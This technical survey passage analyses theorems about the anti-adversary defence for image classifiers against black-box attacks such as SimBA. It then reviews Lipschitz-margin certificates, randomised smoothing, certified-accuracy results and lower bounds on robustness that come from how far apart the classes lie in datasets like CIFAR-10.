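The black-box theorem concerns a slightly altered SimBA. The attacker may draw the same pixel more than once, always tests both signs, and moves to whichever of the current point and the two candidates has the highest loss. *Stochastic Three Points Method for Unconstrained Smooth Minimization* (Bergou, Gorbunov and Richtárik, 2019) had already analysed the resulting method.

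Let s be the size of the attacker's step and d the number of pixel values. A randomly chosen entry of the gradient has an average magnitude of ‖∇J‖₁/d, so the descent lemma gives an expected rise in the true-label loss of at least

s‖∇J‖₁/d − Ls²/2

per iteration. Suppose the attacker wants to reach a point where the expected ℓ1 norm of the gradient is below a target ρ. Until then, every iteration raises the expected loss by at least s(ρ/d − Ls/2). If the loss can never exceed J_max, the attacker must reach the target within about

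B_f = (J_max − J(x, y)) / (s(ρ/d − Ls/2))

iterations, each of which takes two queries.

Now the defender adds one step of the same kind. The theorem gives this step a length of (1 − c)s, with c below 1, and puts it on the same pixel that the attacker has just drawn. In the proof, the two moves partly cancel and leave a net step of cs. Putting cs in place of s gives a new budget B_g, and the ratio of the two budgets is

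B_g / B_f = (ρ/d − Ls/2) / (c(ρ/d − Lcs/2))

This is above 1 for every c between 0 and 1. If c is zero or negative, the defender cancels at least the attacker's whole step, and Alfarra and colleagues conclude that SimBA never succeeds.

The second theorem replaces SimBA with an attacker who climbs the gradient of the true-label loss in steps of size α/L, where α is at most 1. The defender takes one gradient step of size (1 − c)α/L the other way. The target ρ now limits the squared ℓ2 norm of the gradient, and the budget grows by the factor

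(2 − α) / ((2 − αc)c)

The black-box ratio has the same form if α is defined as sdL/ρ, the attacker's step as a fraction of the longest step allowed by that theorem.

For α = 1, cancelling half of the attacker's step (c = 0.5) multiplies the budget by about 1.33, and cancelling nine tenths (c = 0.1) multiplies it by about 5.3. The increase is small at c = 0.5 because the guaranteed progress per step is proportional to α(2 − α), which drops only from 1 to 0.75 when the step is halved from 1/L. If the factor of 5.3 applied to SimBA's actual query count, the median cost of attacking a picture would rise from $1.42 to about $7.50.

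### What the theorems assume

Both theorems require a loss that is smooth and bounded above. Cross-entropy has no upper bound in general, though a continuous network's loss is bounded on the box of possible pixel values. But the theorems assume an attack that is not constrained to that box or to any radius, so they count the attack's steps and do not measure how far it moves the image.

The proofs also assume that the base classifier labels the input correctly, which Alfarra and colleagues describe as a simplification made "for ease". The layer pushes the input further into its assigned label, which opposes the attacker's push away from the true label only when the two labels are the same.

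SimBA's step s must be below ρ/(dL), which ensures that a shorter net step means less guaranteed progress. The gradient attacker's limit of α ≤ 1 has the same effect. If α were 1.5, which the theorem excludes, and c were 2/3, the factor would be 0.75. The defender would then improve the attacker's guarantee by shortening an overlong step to the ideal length of 1/L.

The limit on s is severe for realistic attacks. Guo and colleagues used steps of 0.2, which are permitted on a CIFAR-10 picture only if ρ is above 614L. With two classes and a linear margin of slope G, a gradient's ℓ1 norm can be that large only if G is below about 0.36, so a picture has to move almost three units to change the margin by one. On any steeper network of this kind, every input meets the target before the attack begins.

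The appendix adds a condition missing from the main text's statement of the black-box theorem. The loss must be locally monotone, meaning that if a small change to a pixel raises the loss, the opposite change lowers it. The proof relies on this to ensure that the defender's best move is the reverse of the attacker's. The condition fails wherever the loss reaches a peak or trough as a single pixel's value changes.

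Guo and colleagues measured something close to this on an ImageNet network. When they added and subtracted a randomly chosen pixel direction, at least one of the two changes lowered the true label's probability in only 73% of cases. In most of the other 27%, both changes presumably raised it, which local monotonicity rules out. Very short steps make the condition easier to meet, because a smooth loss is nearly linear over short distances, but they also slow the attack.

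### Why the attacker keeps the whole step

In the proofs, the attacker's next position is the current one plus the attacker's move and the defender's move. In practice, the defender's move happens inside the system and is discarded once the classifier has answered, so the attacker builds the next query from the picture they submitted.

The one-dimensional classifier with margin 4z shows the difference. Start SimBA at the positive clean input, z = 1, with a step of 0.3, and let the defender also move the input by 0.3 towards its assigned label. Then c = 0, and by the proof the attacker stays at 1 for ever. The actual attack goes as follows:

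| Attacker's position | Probability of "positive", no defence | Probability of "positive", with the layer | Label in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 98.2% | 99.5% | positive |
| 0.7 | 94.3% | 98.2% | positive |
| 0.4 | 83.2% | 94.3% | positive |
| 0.1 | 59.9% | 83.2% | positive |
| −0.2 | 31.0% | 11.9% | negative |

The attacker succeeds after four steps with or without the layer. SimBA only checks whether the probability of the true label has fallen, and it falls at every step in both columns. The theorem's assumptions can all hold here. The loss rises steadily to the left, so it is locally monotone, and a target of ρ = 1.3 makes 0.3 a permitted step. If the margin levelled off gradually far to the left, the loss would also have an upper bound, without visibly changing the table.

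The same thing happens in any number of dimensions when there are two classes and the margin is linear. Each sign step adds a fixed amount to the margin in favour of the assigned label, so the order of the probabilities stays the same and SimBA takes the same path. If the layer slows SimBA down on a real network, the cause must be the network's curvature. Curvature can make the defended probability rise while the picture itself moves closer to the boundary, an effect the theorem does not cover.

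The table does show how the layer can hamper other attacks. The first step lowers the probability by 3.9 percentage points without the layer and by 1.3 with it. An attacker who estimates gradients from small differences in the scores would therefore have smaller differences to measure, and these are even harder to detect if the service rounds its scores.

The defended loss is also not smooth. The layer moves an input just to the right of zero to 0.3, where the loss for "positive" is 0.26, and an input just to the left to −0.3, where the loss is 1.46. An attack that follows the slope cannot detect this jump in advance. The proofs assume smoothness only for the base classifier, which is enough if the defender's move becomes part of the attacker's position.

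### What the budgets measure

Even if the moves did cancel, the ratio of the budgets would not prove that the attacker needs more queries. Bergou and colleagues present their count as the number of iterations sufficient to reach a small gradient, but Alfarra and colleagues call it the minimum budget that SimBA requires. The attack may need far fewer steps than the sufficient number, with or without the defence, so a larger sufficient number does not show which attack finishes first. Proving that the defence forces the attacker to use more queries would require a lower bound on the number of steps against the defended classifier.

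A small gradient is also the wrong target for an attack on a label, which can succeed without reaching one. For a confident classifier, the gradient may already be small before the attack starts. At z = 1 the gradient of the true-label loss has a magnitude of 0.07, so an attacker aiming for a gradient below 0.1 would stop before making any queries. The guarantee of Bergou and colleagues covers only the best point visited, as does the bound for ordinary gradient steps, and holds only on average over the random directions.

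### Preserving a label and recovering one

The layer cannot recover the correct label once the attack has succeeded. In the one-dimensional example, a step that reduces the loss for the assigned label moves the attacked input from −0.2 further into the wrong region, whatever the step size.

The anti-adversary layer is therefore meant to preserve a label that the input still has. The re-attacks of Morimoto and colleagues and Hedge Defense are instead meant to recover a true label that the input has lost, and they sometimes spoil a correct one. Preserving the label makes no difference to the answer for a single input, since the base classifier would have given the same label. It matters only over a series of queries, where a misleading answer to one query may lead the attacker to choose the next one badly.

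Alfarra and colleagues accept that an attacker who knows about the layer can find a perturbation that fools the base classifier, and that it will fool the defended classifier too. They conclude that the base classifier's robust accuracy is a lower bound on the defended classifier's. Their argument actually gives an upper bound, because if everything that fools the base classifier also fools the defended one, the defended one can't be more robust. The lower bound holds because the layer almost never turns a correct label into a wrong one. Together, the two bounds mean that the defended classifier has practically the same robust accuracy as the base classifier.

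This equality also limits the layer's protection in the black-box case. An attacker who has a copy of the base classifier can search for a perturbation offline, without the layer or any limit on queries, and submit only the final image. The layer therefore doesn't protect a service built on a publicly released network against this attack. It gives some protection if the network is secret, unless the attacker can find perturbations on a similar network that also work on the secret one.

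### The original results

The layer performed very well against attackers who do search through it. Alfarra and colleagues first tested normally trained networks against two black-box attacks, Bandits and NES, which both estimate the gradient from the scores the classifier returns. They used 1,000 CIFAR-10 and 500 ImageNet pictures, with smaller defensive steps of 0.01. They compared the layer with SND, a defence that adds a little random noise to each query.

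| Dataset and attack | No defence | SND | Anti-adversary layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean pictures | 93.7% | 92.9% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Bandits, 5,000 queries | 24.0% | 84.5% | 85.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Bandits, 10,000 queries | 17.2% | 84.3% | 86.4% |
| CIFAR-10, NES, 5,000 queries | 5.8% | 30.3% | 77.0% |
| CIFAR-10, NES, 10,000 queries | 4.8% | 25.5% | 72.7% |
| ImageNet, clean pictures | 79.2% | 79.2% | 79.2% |
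| ImageNet, Bandits, 10,000 queries | 58.2% | 73.2% | 74.4% |
| ImageNet, NES, 10,000 queries | 21.0% | 60.2% | 66.0% |

The layer outperformed random noise in every test, by a wide margin against NES on CIFAR-10. Without the layer, NES found wrong labels for all but 4.8% of the CIFAR-10 pictures. If an attacker submitted those same perturbed pictures to the defended network, its accuracy would also fall to about 4.8%, because the layer would leave the wrong labels in place. The defended network's 72.7% accuracy against NES therefore measures how often NES fails to find an error that exists.

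The Bandits results don't fit the theorems' account of a slower attacker. A slower attack should do better with twice as many queries, but on CIFAR-10, accuracy with the layer was slightly higher after 10,000 queries than after 5,000. The difference may be chance, with only 1,000 images, but the attack looks more stuck than slow.

Alfarra and colleagues also added the layer to five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. The most robust was trained with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs. The layer raised this network's accuracy from 66.2% to 80.7% under Square and from 60.53% to 79.21% under AutoAttack. The average gain under AutoAttack was about 19 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 on CIFAR-100. SND, by contrast, cut the AWP network's accuracy under AutoAttack to 27.04% and its clean accuracy from 88.25% to 70.03%.

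The AutoAttack gain has the same weakness as the NES result. AutoAttack had already found pictures that lower the undefended network's accuracy to 60.53%, and those pictures would lower the defended network's accuracy to about the same level.

Accuracy generally rose when the defender took more or longer steps. On the AWP network, accuracy under AutoAttack was 68.57% with a single step of 10/255, 74.47% with a single step of 0.15, and 79.21% with two steps of 0.15. A third step raised it further, and with two steps, every step size from 8/255 to 0.3 gained at least ten points. But on a network trained with MART, another variant of adversarial training, lengthening a single step from 10/255 to 0.15 raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 64.51% to 67.42% and lowered it under Square from 75.47% to 70.00%.

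Alfarra and colleagues take the trend as evidence that a more confident classifier is more robust. The trend is equally good evidence that a stronger push hides the existing errors better, because the step size barely affects which inputs the classifier mislabels.

An attack that uses only labels can separate these explanations, because the layer changes scores but not labels. Alfarra and colleagues ran two such attacks on 100 pictures with the AWP network. Accuracy under one attack was 86% with and without the layer. Under the other, it was 85% without the layer and 86% with it, a difference of one picture. Both attacks were weak, since they barely lowered accuracy from the 88% the network reached on clean pictures. Croce and colleagues later used a more efficient label-only attack and measured 66.6% accuracy with and without the layer.

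## Putting the guarantee in the classifier: Lipschitz bounds and smoothing

The anti-adversary layer doesn't correct the base classifier's errors, and the other recovery methods depend on finding a good direction from x' alone. An alternative is to build a classifier whose label provably can't change within the attack radius. If it labels the clean input correctly, it also labels the perturbed input correctly, so there is nothing to recover. The proof covers every perturbation within that radius, however the attacker finds it and however much they know about the defence.

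### The margin bound

Let M be the margin at a clean input x with label y. Suppose that the difference between any two scores has Lipschitz constant K. A perturbation δ can then reduce the lead of y over another class j by at most K‖δ‖:

z_y(x + δ) − z_j(x + δ) ≥ M − K‖δ‖

The right-hand side stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ is below M/K, so the robust radius is at least M/K. In the road-sign example, "stop" led by 2, so if K is 4, no change shorter than 0.5 can alter the label.

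In the one-dimensional example with margin 4z, K is also 4. The clean inputs at 1 and −2 have margins of 4 and 8, so the bound gives the true radii, 1 and 2. The bound is exact here because the margin is linear. On a curved margin it can be far too low, because it assumes the margin falls at the steepest possible rate all the way to the decision boundary.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) points out that Lipschitz continuity is enough for the margin bound, so the bound also covers ReLU networks. The recovery theorems, by contrast, need a smooth loss.

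We often know a Lipschitz constant K₀ for the whole score vector, measured in the ℓ2 norm. Each score difference then has a Lipschitz constant of at most √2·K₀. In the worst case, one score rises by t and the other falls by t, which changes their difference by 2t but moves the vector by only √2·t. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) therefore give the certified radius as M/(√2·K₀) in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*.

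### Multiplying the constants of the layers

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues had already shown how to bound K₀. A network is a chain of layers, so if each layer can lengthen a change by at most some factor, the network can lengthen it by at most the product of those factors. For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, the factor is W's largest singular value, the most by which W can stretch any vector. ReLU units and max-pooling can't lengthen a change at all. For ℓ∞ perturbations, *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) uses the same product, but replaces each matrix's largest singular value with the largest sum of absolute values in any of its rows.

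For AlexNet, an early deep network for ImageNet, the factors of the eight weight layers ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 793,000. With this constant, a margin of 10 certifies a radius of about 0.000009, far below the smallest change to a colour value that an image file can store, which is about 0.004. Szegedy and colleagues stressed that a large bound does not prove that attacks exist, although a small one would rule them out.

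*Parseval Networks* (2017) notes that a network's Lipschitz constant can grow exponentially with depth. Twenty layers that each double a change would give a factor of about a million. But multiplying the layers' constants may overstate the true constant. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 10, so the product is 100, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

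The product also doesn't account for ReLU units that output zero and so pass on no change. Finlay, Calder and colleagues warn in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust* (2018) that neglecting the activations can make the bound too large by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of layers.

Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how much each step loosens the certificate on a network with ordinary training. The product bound was 39.9 times the steepest slope they found anywhere, and that slope was 1.13 times the steepest one they found near the input. The smallest attack DeepFool found was 1.82 times the radius computed from that local slope. Together these factors make the certified radius about 82 times smaller than the attack, and most of the gap comes from multiplying the layers' bounds.

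The figure of 39.9 may be too high, because a search for the steepest point can miss it. For the same reason, the largest gradient found in a search can't replace K in a certificate. Finlay and colleagues note that the largest gradient on the training data can grossly underestimate the true constant.

### Local constants

A global Lipschitz constant has to hold even where the classifier changes fastest. In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) argue that this suits robust classifiers badly, because ideally they are almost constant within each class and change sharply between classes. The global constant is then set by the transitions, which may be far from the input.

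They use the slope near x instead. Let K(R) be the largest gradient norm of any score difference within a distance R of x. The label can't change within a radius of

min{R, M/K(R)}

This holds for every R, so we can choose the R that gives the largest radius. A larger R allows a larger certified radius but may include steeper regions. The published theorem treats each rival class separately, which can give a slightly larger radius. The proof integrates the slope along the line from x to x + δ, as in the proof of the descent lemma.

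The curved margin that defeated gradient steps earlier shows the difference:

m(z) = 3.5 · max(0, z + 0.1)² − 0.035

The function gets steeper without limit to the right, so it has no global Lipschitz constant. At the clean input z = 1, the margin is 4.2 and K(R) is 7(1.1 + R). The two terms in the bound are equal at R = 0.4, so the certified radius is 0.4. The true robust radius is 1. The certificate falls short because it uses the steepest slope within the certified radius, which occurs at z = 1.4, on the side away from the boundary.

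Hein and Andriushchenko's local constants were up to 8 times smaller than the global ones. They also penalised differences between the gradients of the class scores during training, which enlarged the certified radii and the smallest successful attacks while keeping accuracy similar. But they computed the bound only for kernel methods and for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation. The computation required grows rapidly with more layers, and computing the exact local constant of a general network is intractable.

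### Training for large certificates

Tsuzuku and colleagues made the certificate part of training. At each step, their method computes the product bound K₀, adds √2·K₀·c to every score except the true label's, where c is the radius the trainer wants to certify, and then applies the usual loss. With √2·K₀ = 4 and c = 0.3, the earlier road-sign scores of 4, 2 and 0 become 4, 3.2 and 1.2, and the loss for "stop" rises from 0.14 to 0.41.

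Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't help certify the picture, because K₀ grows tenfold along with the margin, so training has to increase the ratio of the margin to K₀. Computing K₀ adds about as much work as one more picture in each training batch. If c is extremely large, the best solution is a network that gives every input the same scores, which makes it stable but unable to distinguish between classes.

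Most later work fixes the constant of each layer at 1. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, group the methods by where they impose the constraint. *Parseval Networks* puts it in the loss, with a penalty that pulls each weight matrix towards an orthogonal one, which preserves the length of every vector. The penalty doesn't guarantee that the matrix ends up exactly orthogonal. Other methods compute the matrix from unconstrained numbers with a formula that always gives a constant of at most 1. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, start from orthogonal matrices, use training steps that keep them orthogonal up to small numerical errors, and correct those errors after each pass through the data.

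Orthogonal layers make the product bound much tighter, because no layer stretches one direction more than another. The design of networks has changed since AlexNet, but *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) still derives its general network bound from the same product.

Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network, ResNet-56, gives the image a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of length 0.07 reduces that to zero. A network with Lipschitz constant 1 certifies a radius of 0.24 with a margin of only 0.34. A large margin is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless one also knows the network's slope.

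In principle, the constraint need not reduce accuracy much. With two classes, the distance to the decision boundary, counted as negative on one side, changes by no more than the distance the input moves. A network that used this distance as its score would have a Lipschitz constant of 1, and its certificates would equal the true robust radii. Some architectures with constant 1 can approximate any function with that constant on a bounded region, but the proofs that Brau and colleagues cite cover only networks with a single output. Attention layers, the core of transformer networks, have no finite Lipschitz constant in their standard form, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

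### What the bound means for a wrong label

The margin bound never uses the fact that y is correct. A certificate shows a stable label, not a correct one, as Brau and colleagues emphasise, so the bound protects wrong labels too. If x' has a wrong label with margin M, no change shorter than M/K can remove it. Every recovery method that perturbs the input needs a defence radius of at least

ε_d ≥ M/K

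whatever direction it chooses and however many steps it takes. In the one-dimensional example, the attacked input at −0.2 has a wrong margin of 0.8, so the defender must be able to move it by at least 0.2. An attacker who knows ε_d can put the label beyond recovery by continuing until the wrong class leads by more than K·ε_d, if the attack radius allows it.

The same constant limits how much an attacker can reduce the margin. If the clean input has margin M_x, then after a perturbation of size ε the true label trails the wrong one by at most Kε − M_x. The minimum defence radius given by the bound is therefore at most ε − M_x/K, which in the example is again 1.2 − 1 = 0.2.

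If K is a loose product bound, M/K is close to zero, so the minimum is correct but uninformative. A local Lipschitz constant around x' gives a more useful minimum.

A defender can also use the certificate at x' to check whether an attack could have changed the label. If the certified radius at x' is greater than ε, the classifier must give the clean input the same label, so the label at x' can be wrong only if the classifier also mislabels the clean input.

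However, an attacker can shrink the certificate without changing the label. If the clean input has a certified radius r, the certificate at x' may be as small as r − ε, so it is guaranteed to exceed ε only if r exceeds 2ε. If r is between ε and 2ε, the label stays correct, but the defender may be unable to confirm it. Tramèr's conversion between detectors and classifiers involves the same factor of two.

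### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtain certificates without constraining the network. To label an input using any base classifier f, they add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel in many copies of the input and return the label that f gives most often.

Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the winning label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier keeps its label for every ℓ2 perturbation shorter than

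R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because a standard normal variable is below 1.28 with probability 0.9.

In practice, we usually have only a lower bound p on p_A. The runner-up's probability is then at most 1 − p, and the radius becomes σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64, which exceeds the ℓ2 attack radius of 0.5 that RobustBench uses for CIFAR-10.

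To prove the two-class case, Cohen and colleagues look for the worst possible base classifier. Among all those that give label A to a share p_A of the noisy copies of x, which one loses A fastest when the attacker moves x by δ? It is the one with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. After the move, its probability for A is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

This probability is above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Since the base classifier might be this one, nobody can prove a larger radius from p_A alone. The theorem holds for any f, including a network of any size and architecture.

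Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) give a shorter proof based on a Lipschitz property in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. For any f, Φ⁻¹ of each class's probability under noise is 1/σ-Lipschitz in x. The difference between two such functions therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2/σ. Using the functions as class scores in the margin bound gives R.

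In the example with σ = 0.5, the two scores are 1.28 and −1.28. The margin is 2.56 and K is 4, so the radius is again 0.64. The bound on wrong labels also applies to the smoothed classifier. If a wrong label wins on 90% of the noisy copies of x', a defender must move x' by at least 0.64 to make the smoothed classifier stop predicting that label.

Smoothing takes a lot of computation because nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a deep network, so the defender has to estimate it from samples. Hu and colleagues put this at thousands to tens of thousands of network evaluations per picture, with a remaining chance of a false certificate that is typically below 0.1%.

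The number of samples also limits the radius. If all N copies get the same label, one can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p_A is at least 0.001^(1/N). With σ = 0.5, the radius can then be at most about 1.23 with 1,000 copies and 1.60 with 10,000. More noise raises the limit but makes the picture harder to classify.

### What smoothing offers a recovery method

Averaging over Gaussian noise turns a ReLU network's output, and even its label, into a smooth function of the input. The smoothed probability of any class has a smoothness constant L of at most 0.48/σ², or about 1.9 for σ = 0.5. A defender can therefore choose a valid step size for gradient steps on this probability, for any network, without estimating L.

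Smoothing can also remove a plateau. In the curved example, the gradient at −0.2 was zero. With σ = 0.5, the classifier labels 34% of the noisy copies "positive", and the slope of that share is 0.74. One step of size 1/L towards "positive" moves the input to 0.18, where the label is correct.

This works because the noise reaches beyond the plateau, but it may not reach that far from deep inside a wrong region. If the true label has a smoothed probability of 0.001, the Lipschitz property limits the slope of that probability to less than 0.007. Smoothing therefore satisfies the smoothness condition but doesn't guarantee a useful slope, and the defender still has to find out which label's probability to raise.

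The defender must also estimate the gradient from samples. Salman and colleagues compared two ways to do this when attacking smoothed classifiers. Their preferred method averages the network's probabilities over N noisy copies of the picture and differentiates the logarithm of the average, which takes N forward and backward passes. The estimate is biased for finite N but converges to the true gradient as N grows. They used up to 128 copies and found little benefit in more. A 20-step recovery with 128 copies at each step would take 2,560 forward and backward passes per picture.

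Their alternative needs no gradients from the network. By a result called Stein's lemma, the gradient of the smoothed output equals the average of

(δ/σ²) · F(x + δ)

over the noise δ, where F is the output for one class. This estimate is unbiased and works even if F reveals only labels. But the resulting attack was weak, and Salman and colleagues suspect that the estimate varies too much.

A rough calculation supports them. On a CIFAR-10 image, even where the smoothed probability is as steep as it can be, 128 label-only samples give a direction whose cosine with the true gradient is about 0.11. By the formula for imperfect directions, this multiplies the guaranteed number of steps by about 76. Raising the cosine to 0.7 takes nearly 10,000 samples.

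Smoothing can also be combined with recovery so that the whole system has a certificate. The theorem allows any base classifier, so f can be a recovery step followed by a network. In diffusion-denoised smoothing, a diffusion model (a network trained to remove noise from images) cleans each noisy copy before an ordinary classifier labels it. The diffusion model's task is easier than that of the recovery methods described earlier, because it only has to remove random noise of a known size, and the certificate covers the attacker's perturbation.

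### Certified accuracy in practice

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. Hu and colleagues report the following results for networks with Lipschitz constant 1 under ℓ2 perturbations. BRONet, from 2025, was generally the strongest earlier network in their comparison. "Extra data" means additional training images generated by a diffusion model.

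| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy | Radius 36/255 | Radius 72/255 | Radius 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BRONet | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10, BRONet, extra data | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt, extra data | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100, LipNeXt, extra data | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |

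With extra data, LipNeXt improved clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5.5 percentage points but certified accuracy at the largest radius by only 1.3. It also had over seven times as many parameters as BRONet.

On ImageNet, a LipNeXt network with two billion parameters reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 without extra data. BRONet had reached 40.7% certified accuracy at that radius with extra data. At a radius of 1, a separately trained LipNeXt network reached 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 14.2% for an earlier network.

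Smoothing certifies more at large radii. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues had already reported about 37% on ImageNet at a radius of 1. On CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues certified 63% at a radius of 0.5, which is larger than 108/255. They trained the base classifier on attacks against the smoothed one and, for this result, also used pre-training or extra unlabelled images. These figures use the best settings for each radius, so no single classifier achieves all of them. Hu and colleagues note that sampling takes so much computation that most tests of smoothing have used 1,000 images or fewer.

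More recent work on smoothing focuses on the denoiser. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) finds that diffusion models misestimate the added noise, so the denoised images differ slightly from those the classifier was trained on. According to the paper, training the classifier to tolerate this difference gave the best certified ℓ2 accuracy so far on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

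*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) instead guides the denoising over several steps. The paper tests this on 250 ImageNet images, with σ between 1 and 2 and a classifier that is 88.6% accurate on clean images. Taking five votes instead of one raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy.

A diffusion model can also be the classifier. It removes noise from the picture once for each possible label and predicts the label with the smallest average error. Because the errors are averaged over Gaussian noise and pixel values are bounded, the scores have a finite Lipschitz constant, so the margin bound applies.

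A certificate can be wrong if the program that computes it has flaws. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the code of GloRo, a method for training certified networks. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test pictures at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded more often than this percentage allows. The power method is a common source of error because it approaches a matrix's largest singular value from below. If it stops early and gives K = 3 instead of 4, a margin of 2 appears to certify a radius of 0.67 instead of 0.5.

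The certified radii are also small compared with the attacks that recovery methods face. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 108/255 covers all ℓ∞ perturbations of size up to only about 2/255. Covering the usual 8/255 takes an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. Salman and colleagues certified about 25% of images at a radius of 1.75. Bartoldson and colleagues reached a far higher 74% at 8/255, but they measured it against existing attacks, and no proof rules out a better one.

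## Whether the perturbed input still determines its label

A recovery step and a certified classifier both have to work from x', so neither can reliably output a label that x' no longer determines. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, even the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues misclassifies about a quarter of the attacked images. If x' still determines the label in those cases, the classifier's boundary is in the wrong place and a recovery step might correct the error, but no recovery method can restore a label that the attack has erased.

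### When two clean inputs can become the same picture

Suppose u and v are clean inputs with different labels, at most 2ε apart. Their midpoint (u + v)/2 is at most ε from each, so an attacker can turn either one into it. A defender who receives the midpoint can't tell which of the two it came from. Any fixed rule outputs a single label there, so it fails on u or on v. If the defender answers at random, the probabilities of the two labels add up to at most one, so the answer is wrong for u or for v with probability at least 1/2. This holds for every method and any amount of computation.

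*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) extends this to whole datasets. The paper takes N pictures from each of two classes and links every two pictures from different classes that lie within 2ε of each other. If at most m linked pairs can be chosen without using any picture twice, every classifier gets at least m of the 2N pictures wrong under attack, because it must err on at least one picture in each pair. The paper also proves that some classifier gets only m wrong, so the lowest possible error is m/(2N). A cat picture linked to two dog pictures forces only one error, because the classifier can get the cat wrong and both dogs right.

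*Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021) uses the same links to bound the loss. For two linked pictures, the worst-case probabilities of their true labels add up to at most one. If the pictures are equally common and have no other links, a classifier minimizes its average loss by making both probabilities one half, which gives a loss of log 2. The general recovery argument needed gradient steps to bring the loss below log 2 to guarantee the right label, which no method can do for both pictures here.

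An attacker can also erase the evidence for a label when it is spread thinly over many pixels. Bhagoji and colleagues solve the case of two classes with normally distributed inputs. Their formula covers, for example, inputs of 3,072 numbers, where each number has a mean of 0.05 in one class and −0.05 in the other, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. The best classifier adds up all the numbers and is wrong only about 0.3% of the time. If an attacker shifts every number by 0.05 towards the other class, the two distributions become identical and no classifier can do better than guessing.

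### When the nearest clean input settles the label

Now suppose that clean inputs with different labels are always more than 2ε apart. Let x' lie within ε of a clean input x with label y, and let v be any clean input with another label. By the triangle inequality,

‖v − x'‖ ≥ ‖v − x‖ − ‖x − x'‖ > 2ε − ε = ε

So v is further from x' than x is. The clean input nearest to x' may not be x, but it must have the label y. A classifier that gives each input the label of its nearest clean input is therefore robust at ε on every clean input.

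Under this condition, every wrong label comes from a misplaced decision boundary. In the one-dimensional example, moving the boundary from zero to −0.5 was enough to label every perturbed input correctly. A recovery step can at best produce the same labels as the better boundary.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, turn the nearest-input rule into a classifier with a Lipschitz bound. Suppose the classes are at least 2r apart. Each class's score is the distance from the input to the nearest clean input of that class, divided by r, and the classifier picks the class with the lowest score. At a clean input, the true class scores 0 and every other class scores at least 2. Each score difference has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2/r, so the margin bound gives a robust radius of at least r.

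Using a single radius for all inputs can waste some of the available robustness. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) points out that a large radius makes the robust neighbourhoods of nearby classes overlap, while a small one provides less protection than is possible where classes are far apart. The paper's preferred classifier assigns each input the label of the nearest possible clean input, which lets the radius vary between inputs.

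### How far apart the classes are in real datasets

Yang and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance from each picture to the nearest training picture with a different label. Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet with nine classes. They also repeated the measurement after assigning the labels at random. The table gives the smallest distances within each training set:

| Dataset | Twice the usual attack radius | Smallest distance, real labels | Smallest distance, random labels |
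|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.200 | 0.737 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.000 |

Every dataset passes with its real labels. On CIFAR-10, the nearest-input rule would be robust on the training pictures up to about 27/255. Test pictures were at least as far from training pictures of other classes as training pictures of different classes were from each other. Yang and colleagues first removed a few pictures that appear under two labels. One SVHN picture is labelled both one and five, and three Restricted ImageNet pictures are labelled both cat and dog. No procedure can label both copies correctly, even without an attack.

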